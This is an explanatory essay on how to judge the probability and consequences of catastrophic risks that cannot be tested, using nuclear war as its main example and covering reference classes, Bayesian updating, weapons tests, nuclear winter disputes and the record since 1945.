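# Judging catastrophic risks that cannot be tested: nuclear war as the example and the analogy

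## Why some risks cannot be tested, and what their probabilities mean

A catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that would kill a large share of humanity or destroy the institutions people need to live. Nuclear war is the most familiar example, and a large asteroid impact is another. The worst are existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) distinguished them from horrible disasters that humanity could eventually recover from, such as a conventional world war.

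People assign probabilities to events like nuclear war, and governments act on those probabilities. An engineer can estimate how often a valve fails by running many valves and counting the failures, but nobody can check the probability of nuclear war this way. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983) that the long-term effects of a nuclear war are not open to experimental verification, "at least not more than once". In *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War* (1986), he wrote that civilian rockets kept failing in unexpected ways, even though the nuclear powers had put their best minds and much national pride into them. The systems that would fight a nuclear war are tested less, he argued, and there would be little opportunity to learn from a failure.

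Some questions cannot be tested only because the test would take too much time and money. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the word "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that scientists can state but cannot answer. One of his examples was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, which engineers had put at around one in ten million per reactor per year. Checking that figure directly would mean building perhaps 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years, and at the estimated rate this would produce only one accident on average. A letter to the journal *Minerva* under the same title objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. Nuclear war raises both kinds. Research can still improve on what physicists know about smoke and fire, but it cannot establish what a particular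 leader will do in a particular week. Weinberg gave the example of President Kennedy, who had to guess what Premier Khrushchev would do in the Cuban crisis.

### Likelihood and severity

*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (National Academies, 2023), a study ordered by the US Congress, defines risk by four questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, what the consequences would be, and over what period. Arguments about nuclear war often fail to separate likelihood from consequences. One standard technique combines them deliberately, multiplying the probability of an accident by the number of deaths it would cause to get the expected number of deaths. Hansson's *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* quotes the example of a reactor meltdown that would kill 50,000 people and has a probability of one in 100 million per reactor-year, which gives 0.0005 expected deaths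 per reactor-year. An accident that kills five people and has a probability of one in 10,000 gives the same product. These products are convenient because analysts can add them up across many kinds of accident, but a reader who sees only 0.0005 cannot tell whether the accident is very rare and kills thousands or is more common and kills a few, or know which of the two multiplied numbers rests on good data.

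Probability and severity are separate quantities, but Baum (2020) points out in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* that the probability of a catastrophe depends on how severe an event must be to count as one. A war in which at least one nuclear weapon explodes is at least as likely as a war in which at least a thousand explode, because every war of the second kind is also a war of the first. An estimate of the "probability of nuclear war" is therefore incomplete unless its author specifies what counts as a nuclear war.

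Conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened or is true, lets us estimate the parts of a risk separately. The chance that a nuclear war ends humanity this century is the chance of a nuclear war this century multiplied by the chance of extinction given that war. With invented figures, a 10% chance of war and a 1% chance of extinction given war make a 0.1% chance of extinction by this route. Two people can agree on the 0.1% but disagree about both factors, and they would then want different policies.

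There is much more evidence about the consequences of nuclear war than about its likelihood. Scientists know a great deal about what a single weapon does, because physicists understand the reactions, governments exploded many devices in tests, and two cities were attacked. The National Academies committee judged that estimates of immediate deaths and injuries are fairly well supported. It had much less confidence in what is known about fires in modern cities, the effects of electromagnetic pulse, the climate after a large war, or how societies would respond. Still, there is some physical or historical evidence on each of these. The committee found little direct evidence about likelihood. It listed seven classes of scenario that could lead to nuclear war, including a deliberate first strike, escalation from a smaller conflict, accident, unauthorized use and action on false information. Because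 these classes overlap, an analyst cannot simply estimate the probability of each and add them up.

### Three routes to a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster has basically only three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability estimate: induction, deduction and subjective judgement. They introduced these categories to criticise forecasts of human extinction from AI, but the categories apply to forecasts of any event.

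Induction starts from past cases. An insurer pricing a car policy looks at how often similar drivers, such as those in the same city, have had accidents. Those drivers are the reference class, the past cases used for comparison, and their accident rate is the base rate. There is more than one reasonable class to choose. The insurer could narrow it by age or type of car, and the estimate would change. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest a change of perhaps 20% for car accidents, which an insurer can tolerate. Estimates for political events can vary far more with the choice of class. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent in 2015 but which an analyst could have counted among failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Someone estimating the chance of nuclear war could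 likewise count calendar years, crises between nuclear-armed states or wars between great powers, and would get a different base rate from each.

Deduction starts from a model that both sides trust. We can infer from a fair die's symmetry that it has a one-in-six chance of landing on four, without any record of past throws. For more complicated events, an analyst can break the path to disaster into steps and multiply their conditional probabilities. How reliable the result is depends on the inputs. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 published claims about such probabilities and describes two estimates of the risk that experiments with modified flu viruses would start a pandemic. One was by Lipsitch and Inglesby, the other by Fouchier. Both used the same simple model, a laboratory infection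 followed by a failure of biosecurity, but their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, a factor of over ten million.

Subjective judgement gives a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. If a coin has already landed under someone's hand, there is no frequency left to discover, but a credence of one half in heads is still sensible for anyone who has not looked. Bostrom holds that decisions about existential risk have to rest on credences, since people must act on what they know at the time, even if it later turns out that there was no danger. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a credence still needs an inductive or deductive basis, and that calling it subjective merely excuses the forecaster from showing one. They add that a forecaster's track record cannot reveal errors about very rare events. Beard and colleagues are more hopeful,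 arguing that a person who holds a credence properly also gives reasons for it, which others can challenge.

The objection justifies asking for those reasons and giving little weight to an unexplained number, but it does not eliminate credences. A government that keeps missiles ready to launch within minutes has taken some view of how likely an attack is and how likely a mistake is, even if no one has written it down.

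### Asteroids, where induction and deduction work together

Asteroid impact is the one existential risk for which Narayanan and Kapoor accept a probability estimate. Nobody has recorded an impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones. Because frequency falls with size in a regular way, they can use the small impacts to estimate how often large ones occur. They then use physics to work out how large an impact must be to cause a global catastrophe. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how much energy it takes to raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture.

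Astronomers can also estimate the chance of an impact from the asteroids' numbers and orbits instead of from past impacts. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) used a model of the asteroid population, built from telescope surveys and corrected for the objects that surveys miss, to generate five million simulated asteroids of roughly 140 metres or more. They computed the path of each over 150 years. Three hit the Earth, which works out to about four chances in a billion per asteroid per year. Astronomers had found 10,502 real objects of this size by mid-2023, which the team took to be about 46% of the total, so there should be about 22,800 in all. Multiplying that total by the yearly chance per asteroid gives about nine impacts per 100,000 years, or one every 11,000 years.

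The estimate rests on only three simulated hits; two would have given six impacts per 100,000 years, and four would have given twelve. But Nugent and colleagues also compare it with estimates going back to 1941, made with quite different methods. Most of these fall between one and ten impacts per 100,000 years, and the highest is fifty. For bodies of a kilometre or more, about the smallest that could plausibly end human life, Bostrom gives a rate of one every 500,000 years. A sevenfold increase in diameter thus makes impacts about 45 times rarer.

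The consequences of a large asteroid impact are harder to estimate than its frequency. Researchers have to infer them from volcanic eruptions, traces of ancient impacts and nuclear tests. One group, whom Nugent and colleagues quote, hoped "that no large-scale terrestrial experiments occur" to correct their theories. For nuclear war, the immediate effects are well documented, but the frequency is hard to estimate. An asteroid follows its orbit regardless of what people think, and telescopes can count thousands of others like it, but there is no similar population of nuclear wars to count. Governments also respond to each other and to the estimates themselves, so an alarming figure may prompt precautions that make it out of date.

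### How evidence should change a credence

Evidence that cannot settle a question can still move a credence, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A claim with a probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, one chance for it against nine chances for its being false. The rule then reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Both probabilities are conditional.

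In an invented example, an analyst gives a 10% credence to the claim that a rival state is preparing an attack. Satellite pictures then show missiles leaving their shelters. The analyst believes such pictures would appear in 80% of cases where a state was preparing to attack and 20% of cases where it was not, because armies also hold exercises. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, which is 4. This raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, and the credence from 10% to 4/13, about 31%. The rival is still more likely not to be preparing an attack, even though the pictures are strongly consistent with one. If such pictures were equally common whether or not a state was preparing to attack, the ratio would be 1 and the credence would stay at 10%.

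Suppose that a colleague had started at 0.1% and saw the same pictures. The same ratio of 4 would raise the colleague's estimate only to 0.4%. Ten further observations of equal strength, each independent of the others, would multiply the odds by about a million and bring both analysts above 99.9%. This is how people who start far apart come to agree in fields with plenty of data. We seldom have ten such observations for catastrophes that have never happened, and much of the disagreement about existential risk is about priors, the credences people hold before looking at the evidence. Beard and colleagues note that priors matter disproportionately when evidence is sparse.

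### From annual risk to century risk

The National Academies committee included the period among its four questions for good reason, since a risk that sounds small for one year can be large over a lifetime. If the probability of an event is *p* in each year, the probability of getting through one year without it is 1 − *p*, and the probability of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability of at least one occurrence is what remains:

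1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An annual risk of 1% comes to about 63% over a century, and an annual risk of 0.1% to about 9.5%. Multiplying the annual risk by 100 is roughly right for the smaller figure but would give 100% for the larger. Weinberg's later essay *Science and Its Limits* used the same arithmetic to judge an accident rate from a safety record. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the world's light-water reactors ran for some 1,500 reactor-years without another core melt. If the true rate had been one per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of going that long without one would have been only 22%.

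The formula assumes that the rate is constant and that the years are independent of each other, and neither assumption fits nuclear war particularly well. Danger rises in a crisis and falls after it, and a crisis can run from one December into the next January. Uncertainty about the rate also affects the calculation. Someone who thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1% a year might average the two to 0.55% and calculate a century risk of 42%. The correct answer is the average of the two century risks, about 36%, because each year without nuclear war is some evidence for the lower rate.

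Researchers have studied the risk of nuclear war using evidence from weapons tests, the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the historical record since 1945, and past false alarms and crises. They have also used models that split the path to war into steps, physical calculations, wargames and expert forecasts. Some writers have drawn analogies from nuclear war to AI.

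## What weapons tests and two bombed cities show about a nuclear war

Governments have tested many parts of a nuclear war, but nobody has tested a whole one. Since 1945 they have exploded more than 2,000 nuclear devices, built houses near some of the explosions to see what would remain, and fired missiles across oceans. Each of these is a component test, an experiment on one part of a catastrophe. Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which the United States bombed in August 1945, show what a single weapon does to a real city. This evidence supports fairly confident statements about one explosion and the area around it, but much weaker ones about hundreds of cities burning in the same week.

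### Explosions, houses and missiles

Designers used most explosive tests to find out whether a device worked and how much energy it released. Operation Dominic, an American series of 1962, included 31 explosions. Twenty tested new designs, six measured weapons effects, and several checked the reliability of existing weapons. Designers could not rely on calculation alone. In 1954 the Castle Bravo device released about two and a half times the energy they had predicted.

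Other experiments measured what an explosion does to its surroundings. In May 1955, American civil defence officials put up houses, power lines and shelters in the Nevada desert, and weapons scientists exploded a 29-kiloton device nearby. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT; the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.) Instruments recorded the blast pressure, so engineers could match each pressure to a degree of damage.

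Engineers can use these results to estimate the blast from weapons far larger than any used on a city, because the distance at which blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the energy released. A one-megaton weapon releases about 67 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. The cube root of 67 is about 4, so the larger weapon does the same blast damage about four times as far away and across about 16 times the area. Tests of weapons from below a kiloton to many megatons support this rule.

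Missile tests usually leave out the nuclear explosive. The US Air Force fires Minuteman intercontinental missiles from California towards Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific with instruments in place of the explosive. These flights test the engines, guidance and re-entry vehicle, while separate explosions tested the warheads. Neither kind of test shows that a warhead will still explode properly after a launch and a hot descent through the atmosphere.

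The United States has tested a strategic missile from launch to nuclear explosion only once. On 6 May 1962, in the Frigate Bird test, the submarine *Ethan Allen* fired a Polaris missile that flew about 1,900 kilometres before its warhead exploded in the air with a force of about 600 kilotons. The United States has never tested an intercontinental missile this way. The Soviet Union flew a live warhead on a missile in 1956, and China did so in 1966.

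Frigate Bird showed that the full sequence could work, but one success is weak evidence of reliability. A missile that works 95% of the time is only 1.9 times as likely to pass a single test as one that works half the time. An attack with hundreds of missiles would also depend on crews, communications and orders that the test did not involve.

In the Starfish Prime test of 9 July 1962, a Thor rocket carried a 1.4-megaton warhead from Johnston Atoll into space so that scientists could study an explosion at high altitude. The test is sometimes wrongly listed as a live test of an intercontinental missile, but the Thor was originally an intermediate-range missile. The electromagnetic pulse put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,450 kilometres away, and the explosion left a belt of high-energy particles around the Earth. The US Air Force built a satellite in sixty days to measure the belt, and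 its readings showed the radiation fading much more slowly than scientists had expected. Scientists had not learned this from tests nearer the ground. After the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union tested only underground, so their later tests could not show how a city burns.

### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

Estimates of how many people the only two nuclear attacks in history had killed by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to about 210,000. The toll is uncertain because the fires destroyed records and nobody knew exactly how many soldiers, labourers and evacuees were in the two cities.

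The cities also burned differently. In Hiroshima the fires merged into a firestorm, in which a single column of rising hot air draws in wind from all sides, and burned about 13 square kilometres. The Nagasaki bomb was more powerful but caused no firestorm, probably because of the uneven terrain (Hess, 2020, *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*). Hess lists the conditions for a firestorm that analysts drew from the mass fires of the Second World War: a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres, half the buildings alight at once, at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre, and wind below 3.6 metres per second. Conventional bombs created these conditions in Hamburg and Dresden. It is much less clear whether nuclear weapons would create them in a modern concrete city, and two wartime Japanese cities with opposite outcomes are too little evidence to settle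 the question.

The evidence on radiation is better. Since 1950, researchers have followed about 120,000 people in the Life Span Study, most of them survivors and the rest residents who were away when the bombs fell. Nobody had measured the survivors' doses, so physicists reconstructed them from where each person had been and what had shielded them. Component tests helped with this. In 1962, American scientists exposed replicas of Japanese houses in Nevada to radiation from a small reactor on a tower to find out how much the houses would block.

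The rate of solid cancers among the survivors rises roughly in proportion to dose. For someone exposed at age 30 to one gray, a dose high enough to cause radiation sickness, the rate at age 70 is nearly half again as high as it would be without the exposure. The rate of leukaemia rises more steeply with dose. Researchers have found no clear increase in inherited disease among survivors' children conceived after the bombings.

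These results do not apply unchanged to every nuclear attack. The survivors received most of their radiation dose at once, from bombs that exploded too high to produce much local fallout. People downwind of a ground-level explosion would absorb radiation over days or weeks. Hiroshima and Nagasaki also received doctors, food and trains from places that still functioned, but a country that had lost a hundred cities would have far less help to send. Multiplying the Hiroshima death toll by the number of bombs would not account for these differences.

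### Fuel, soot and height

The largest estimates of deaths in a nuclear war come from effects that no test has produced. The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, in his notice for CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026) at Stanford, estimates that explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout. Environmental changes and the collapse of society could kill ten times as many as the explosions.

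The environmental effect that worries researchers most is nuclear winter. Burning cities would release soot, the black carbon in smoke. If enough soot reached the stratosphere, above the clouds and rain, it could block sunlight for years, cool the surface and ruin harvests. The estimate of the soot is a product of several factors:

soot aloft = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per unit of burned fuel × share of the soot that escapes rain

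Toon, the climatologist Alan Robock and their colleagues have applied this method to a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. According to Hess, they assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, and that rain would remove 20% of the soot, leaving 5 million tonnes. For that much to remain, the fires would have to produce 6.25 million tonnes over 1,300 square kilometres, or about 4,800 tonnes per square kilometre.

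Researchers can measure the fuel without burning anything. Earlier studies assumed 11 tonnes of fuel per person in the developed world, and the group halved that figure for India and Pakistan. *COMBUST* (Uhl, Cook and colleagues, 2025), whose team includes Robock and Toon, replaced the average for the United States with a map divided into 250-metre squares. The map combines property records with building volumes that other researchers had estimated from satellite data, and adds vehicles, petrol stations and refineries. It shows how much could burn, but not how much would burn after a blast wave had knocked the buildings down, and it covers none of the cities in the India–Pakistan scenario.

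How much soot a war would produce is even less certain. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1990 estimate of 20 to 290 million tonnes for a full war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Most later studies of a full-scale war between the United States and Russia have still used a single figure of 150 million tonnes.

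The soot then has to rise into the stratosphere, where it can remain for years, because rain clears smoke from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. Sunlight can help lift it, since the dark particles absorb the light and warm the air around them. When Robock's team published its first India–Pakistan simulations, an anonymous referee wrote in an *Interactive comment on "Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts"* (2007) that this effect "completely governs the result". The referee noted that the soot properties in the model came mainly from sources like diesel exhaust.

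Wildfires have since shown that self-lofting happens. In 2017, smoke from fires in British Columbia rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres over two months as the sun heated it. The Australian fires of 2019 put 0.9 million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere. Cheung and colleagues estimate that 2.5% of it was soot, which makes about 22,500 tonnes, less than 0.5% of the amount in the India–Pakistan scenario. City smoke should contain a larger share of soot and so heat up more, but nobody has observed a plume as large as the one in that scenario.

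In 1991, retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Carl Sagan had warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disturb the climate of Asia. It darkened and cooled the Gulf region, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and Sagan later acknowledged his mistake. The episode is good evidence that experts can overestimate how high smoke will rise. It does not refute nuclear winter, because fires at oil wells scattered across a desert do not merge into one rising column of smoke, as fires in a city centre can.

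### Two answers for the same war

The best-known version of the prediction for India and Pakistan is in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills, Toon and colleagues, 2014). A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, challenged that prediction in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2018). Both teams assumed the same 100 bombs and used the same global climate model, but they disagreed about the fires.

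| | Mills and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting of the fires | Dense Indian and Pakistani cities | A generic suburb of Atlanta |
| Type of fire | Firestorm, as at Hiroshima | Mass fire without a firestorm |
| Soot entering the climate model | 5 million tonnes | About 3.7 million tonnes |
| Starting height of the soot | About 9 to 13.5 km | Mostly below 12 km |
| Time for the soot to fall to 37% of its initial amount | 8.7 years | 4.2 years |
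| Result | Lowest average surface temperatures in 1,000 years | Small effects, within the first five years |

The amounts of soot are fairly close, so most of the difference in cooling comes from the height at which the soot starts. Mills and colleagues chose their starting height to match simulations of the smoke over Hamburg in the Second World War and over a Canadian wildfire in 2001. Reisner and colleagues calculated theirs with a fire model. They also ran their own simulation with the 5 million tonnes of soot and the starting height that Mills and colleagues had used, and got cooling similar to that in earlier studies. This showed that the two teams disagreed about the smoke, not about how the climate would respond to it.

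Robock, Toon and a colleague replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled the wrong fire. Hess reports their calculation that the suburb held 0.91 grams of fuel per square centimetre and the central target area only 0.14 grams, far below the 4 grams needed for a firestorm. The simulated air was dry and stable, which left out the heat released when water vapour condenses in a smoke cloud, and that heat can drive smoke higher. The simulation also ended after 40 minutes, although the wartime fires burned for hours.

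In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), the Los Alamos modellers conceded that they had not produced a firestorm and that the effect of condensation needed more research. They defended the short simulation by arguing that most of the soot that can reach the upper atmosphere comes out early. They also ran the model with more fuel. Hess reports that increasing the fuel from 1 to 4 grams per square centimetre roughly doubled the soot, while increasing it to 72 grams raised the soot only about sixfold because the fire ran short of oxygen. The team added that it had overstated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100 by assuming that all the burned fuel became soot. Multiplying 3.7 million tonnes by six and dividing by 10 to 100 gives roughly 0.2 to 2 million tonnes, well under 5 million.

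That calculation depends on the accuracy of the fire model. The Los Alamos team argues that firestorms are unlikely in South Asian cities because concrete burns poorly and falls as rubble that smothers the flames. This is plausible, but to trust the model on this point, we need to see it produce a firestorm where one is known to have happened. Robock's group objected that the team had not shown its model could produce one at all. A weakness of the group's own work is that it assumed a firestorm and a smoke height for every target, although Nagasaki had no firestorm.

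A third study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), suggests that both results could be right for different targets. Modellers at Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons-design laboratory, simulated individual smoke plumes and fed the resulting soot into a climate model. According to a summary by ZME Science, fires in dense cities lowered global temperatures by 1 to 1.5°C, while suburban fires had little or no effect.

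Livermore is a weapons laboratory, yet it found substantial cooling when dense cities burned. This complicates a common account of the dispute, which Ross (2025) describes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* as a split between university scientists, who expect severe cooling, and weapons-laboratory scientists, whose employers have an interest in playing it down. The pattern is real enough to justify reading both sides carefully, but employers' interests are not evidence about physical questions such as how much fuel there is in Karachi.

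### Cooling, harvests and famine

There is better evidence for the next step, that soot in the stratosphere would cool the surface. Volcanic eruptions also put particles into the stratosphere that block sunlight. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the Earth cooled by about half a degree and then recovered within a few years, much as climate models predicted. But volcanic particles mainly reflect sunlight, while soot absorbs it and heats the stratosphere. Pinatubo is therefore a test of how the surface responds to less sunlight, but not of how long soot would stay in the stratosphere.

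In simulations of a war between the United States and Russia that produces 150 million tonnes of soot, temperatures fall by nearly 10°C within two or three years, and average precipitation falls by 58%. The modeller Joshua Coupe told Eos, a science magazine, that sunlight at the surface would drop by about 75%. No volcanic eruption since thermometers came into use has had effects close to these.

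Predictions for smaller wars can depend heavily on the model. Cheung and colleagues simulated the effects of 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot with a Canadian climate model that earlier nuclear winter researchers had not used. The model produced lasting cooling, but in the 12-million-tonne case the first summer was on average 0.36°C warmer than normal. The model represents the stratosphere coarsely, so the warming may not appear in a better simulation.

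A new simulation may reuse earlier estimates, and it adds no evidence for those. *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia* (Piacente, 2026) describes a University of Exeter study that simulated a nuclear conflict on the Russian–Ukrainian border. The study found cooling of about 1°C across the northern hemisphere in the first year, with up to 5°C in parts of Russia. But it took its figure of 5 million tonnes of soot from earlier work, so it does not independently support that figure.

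The most widely quoted famine estimates come from *Global food insecurity and famine* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022). The paper models major crops and wild-caught fish after six nuclear wars, which produce between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot. It estimates that more than 2 billion people could die after one of the larger wars between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after a war between the United States and Russia. For the smallest war, with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs and 5 million tonnes of soot, it estimates that about 255 million people would be without food after two years.

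Each figure assumes a given amount of soot, so the dispute about fires affects all of them. The estimates also assume that countries stop trading food. People could adapt, for instance by eating the crops they now feed to animals and wasting less food, but CU Boulder's *Nuclear war would cause global famine and kill billions, study finds* (2022) reports that these two measures would help little in the worst cases. The crop models left out damage from extra ultraviolet light, which would reduce harvests further. Even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion people alive, and a 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, judges it unlikely that a nuclear war would directly cause extinction.

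There is some historical evidence for the link between cold and hunger. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 cooled the climate and led to failed harvests in Europe and New England the following year. Those societies farmed very differently from ours, and the cooling was far smaller than in the worst nuclear scenarios.

### From the parts to the whole

Tests of parts can justify a claim about something larger when a reliable rule connects them, as with blast damage. Engineers know what pressure does to a wall and what pressure a bomb produces at a given distance, and they can use the cube-root rule to scale results from small bombs to large ones. There is good evidence for several parts of the nuclear winter theory, but no equally reliable rule for combining them and scaling them up.

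The simulations suggest that a researcher who assumes twice as many bombs would cause twice as much cooling could be wrong at every step of the calculation, overestimating some effects and underestimating others. At Los Alamos, 72 times as much fuel produced only about six times as much soot. In the Canadian model, twice as much soot put 2.6 times as much above roughly 15 kilometres, because a thicker cloud lifts itself more strongly. At very large amounts of soot, the dimming levels off because a sky that is already dark cannot get much darker.

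Errors also build up along the chain. Suppose that each of the five factors in the soot formula is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. If all five are wrong in the same direction, the answer is wrong by a factor of 32. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error is a factor of about five. An estimate of 5 million tonnes would then have a range of about 1 million to 25 million, before including the uncertainty from modelling the climate and harvests.

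The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested, reached a similar judgement but gave no numbers. Its committee found that uncertainty grows at each step from detonation to famine. The largest gaps in knowledge are about fires and their emissions, and about how ecosystems and societies respond. The committee warned that past city fires may be poor guides to modern ones, and that ecologists cannot simply reverse the results of studies of gradual warming to predict how ecosystems would respond to sudden cooling. It thought many earlier studies had used unrealistically large wars, and proposed four scenarios of 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It ran no simulations and did not say which side was right about the soot.

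Researchers could gather some of the missing evidence. Hess calls for experiments on whether modern building materials burn, and for surveys of what buildings contain. The National Academies committee wants researchers to run the same scenarios in different models, as climate scientists already do for global warming, to see where the results differ. A United Nations scientific panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

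## What the years since 1945 without nuclear war show

Weapons tests show what a nuclear explosion would do to a city, but not how likely a war is. The most obvious evidence about likelihood is that no state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, a record that had lasted 81 years by October 2026. Some people credit deterrence, the threat of retaliation meant to prevent a first attack, and others credit luck. We can use statistics to work out how much a record of this length should change our estimate of the risk, but not to settle that argument.

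A clean record can be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the engineer Martin Hellman gives the example of Concorde, which had no fatal accidents before July 2000. The fleet had made so few flights that a single crash changed its statistical ranking from the safest airliner to the most dangerous.

### Zero events in 81 years

With a constant annual risk *p* and independent years, the probability of 81 years without a nuclear war is

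(1 − *p*)⁸¹

If the annual risk of nuclear war had been 10%, the chance of having none since 1945 would be about 1 in 5,000. The chance would be 1.6% at an annual risk of 5%, 44% at 1%, and 92% at 0.1%. The absence of nuclear war is therefore strong evidence against very high risks, but it is consistent with a risk of 1% a year, which most people would find alarming.

Statisticians often summarise this kind of record with an upper bound. They look for the annual risk at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

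(1 − *p*)⁸¹ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 3.6%

Dividing 3 by the number of years gives nearly the same answer, 3.7%, and this shortcut works for any long run without an event.

The 95% upper bound means that any annual risk above 3.6% would produce a record with no nuclear war since 1945 less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true risk is below 3.6%. An analyst might have strong separate reasons to think that the annual risk is 5% rather than 0.1%, and put the odds at 99 to 1. The record is about 59 times as probable if the risk is 0.1%, so the odds fall to 99 to 59, but the analyst should still be 63% confident in the higher figure. The bound is also not an estimate of the risk, since a risk of zero would fit the record perfectly.

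To get an estimate, we need some assumption about the risk before we look at the record. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. Weighting each value by how well it predicts the record and taking the average gives his rule of succession. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the probability that it happens in the next trial is

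(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With no wars in 81 years, this comes to 1/83, or about 1.2% for the next year. The rule works as though we had added two imaginary years to the record, one with a war and one without. Someone who applied it in August 1945, with no record to use, would have put the chance of a nuclear war within a year at 50%. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to values of *p* near 0 and near 1, and leads to an estimate of about 0.6%. Both estimates use the same history, but because it contains no wars, the numerator comes entirely from the prior.

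Under Laplace's assumption, the chance of another 100 years without nuclear war is 82/182, or 45%, which leaves a 55% chance of at least one nuclear war. If the risk stayed at 1.2% a year, rather than falling with each year without war, the chance of at least one would be 70%.

Much of the disagreement about nuclear risk is about whether the annual probability is closer to 1% or to 0.1%, and the record does little to settle it. The chance of 81 years without nuclear war is about 92% if the annual risk is 0.1% and about 44% if it is 1%, a ratio of about 2.1. Someone who began with equal credence in the two figures should now have about 68% credence in 0.1%. The ratio would reach 20 to 1 only after about 330 years without nuclear war, counted from 1945. The record is even less useful for distinguishing 0.1% from 0.01%, because 81 years without nuclear war would be very likely under either.

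### Years, crises and kinds of war

The count is 81 years if we start in 1945, but there are reasons to start later. Before August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, only the United States had nuclear weapons, so no war between two nuclear powers could have happened. Hellman starts in 1955, when he thinks nuclear deterrence began. Someone who thinks the Cold War tells us little about the present might start in 1991.

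| Start of the count | Clean years by 2026 | 95% upper bound on annual risk | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945, after Nagasaki | 81 | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| 1949, first Soviet test | 77 | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 1955, Hellman's choice | 71 | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| 1991, end of the Soviet Union | 35 | 8.2% | 2.7% |

Starting the count in 1955 instead of 1945 barely changes the figures. Starting in 1991 more than doubles both, only because a shorter record is weaker evidence, even though people often choose 1991 because they think the world has become safer. The figures also depend on whether we count the two bombings of 1945. If we treat them as one nuclear war in 82 calendar years, Laplace's rule gives 2/84, or 2.4%.

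The risk of nuclear war has clearly not been constant since 1945. Hellman thinks that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 probably carried more than 10% of all the risk between 1955 and 2021, though it was only 0.13% of that period. He still uses a constant risk for the future, reasoning that we have little idea when the next such month will come. This is reasonable as a long-run average, but we cannot learn from the record how the risk was spread over time. A 50% chance of war in 1962 and a 0.1% chance in every other year would give a 46% chance of no nuclear war since 1945, almost exactly the same as a steady 1% a year. To distinguish between these histories, we would need to know how close the world came to war in 1962, which is why researchers also study near misses.

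If most of the danger comes in crises, we might count crises instead of years. Suppose there have been ten serious ones since 1945 (an invented number, since historians disagree about which to include). Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next crisis ends in nuclear war. With one crisis about every eight years, the annual risk is again about 1%. The two methods give different answers if crises become more or less frequent. For a decade with ten crises, counting crises gives a 48% chance of nuclear war, but counting years gives only 11%, because it ignores how many crises a year contains.

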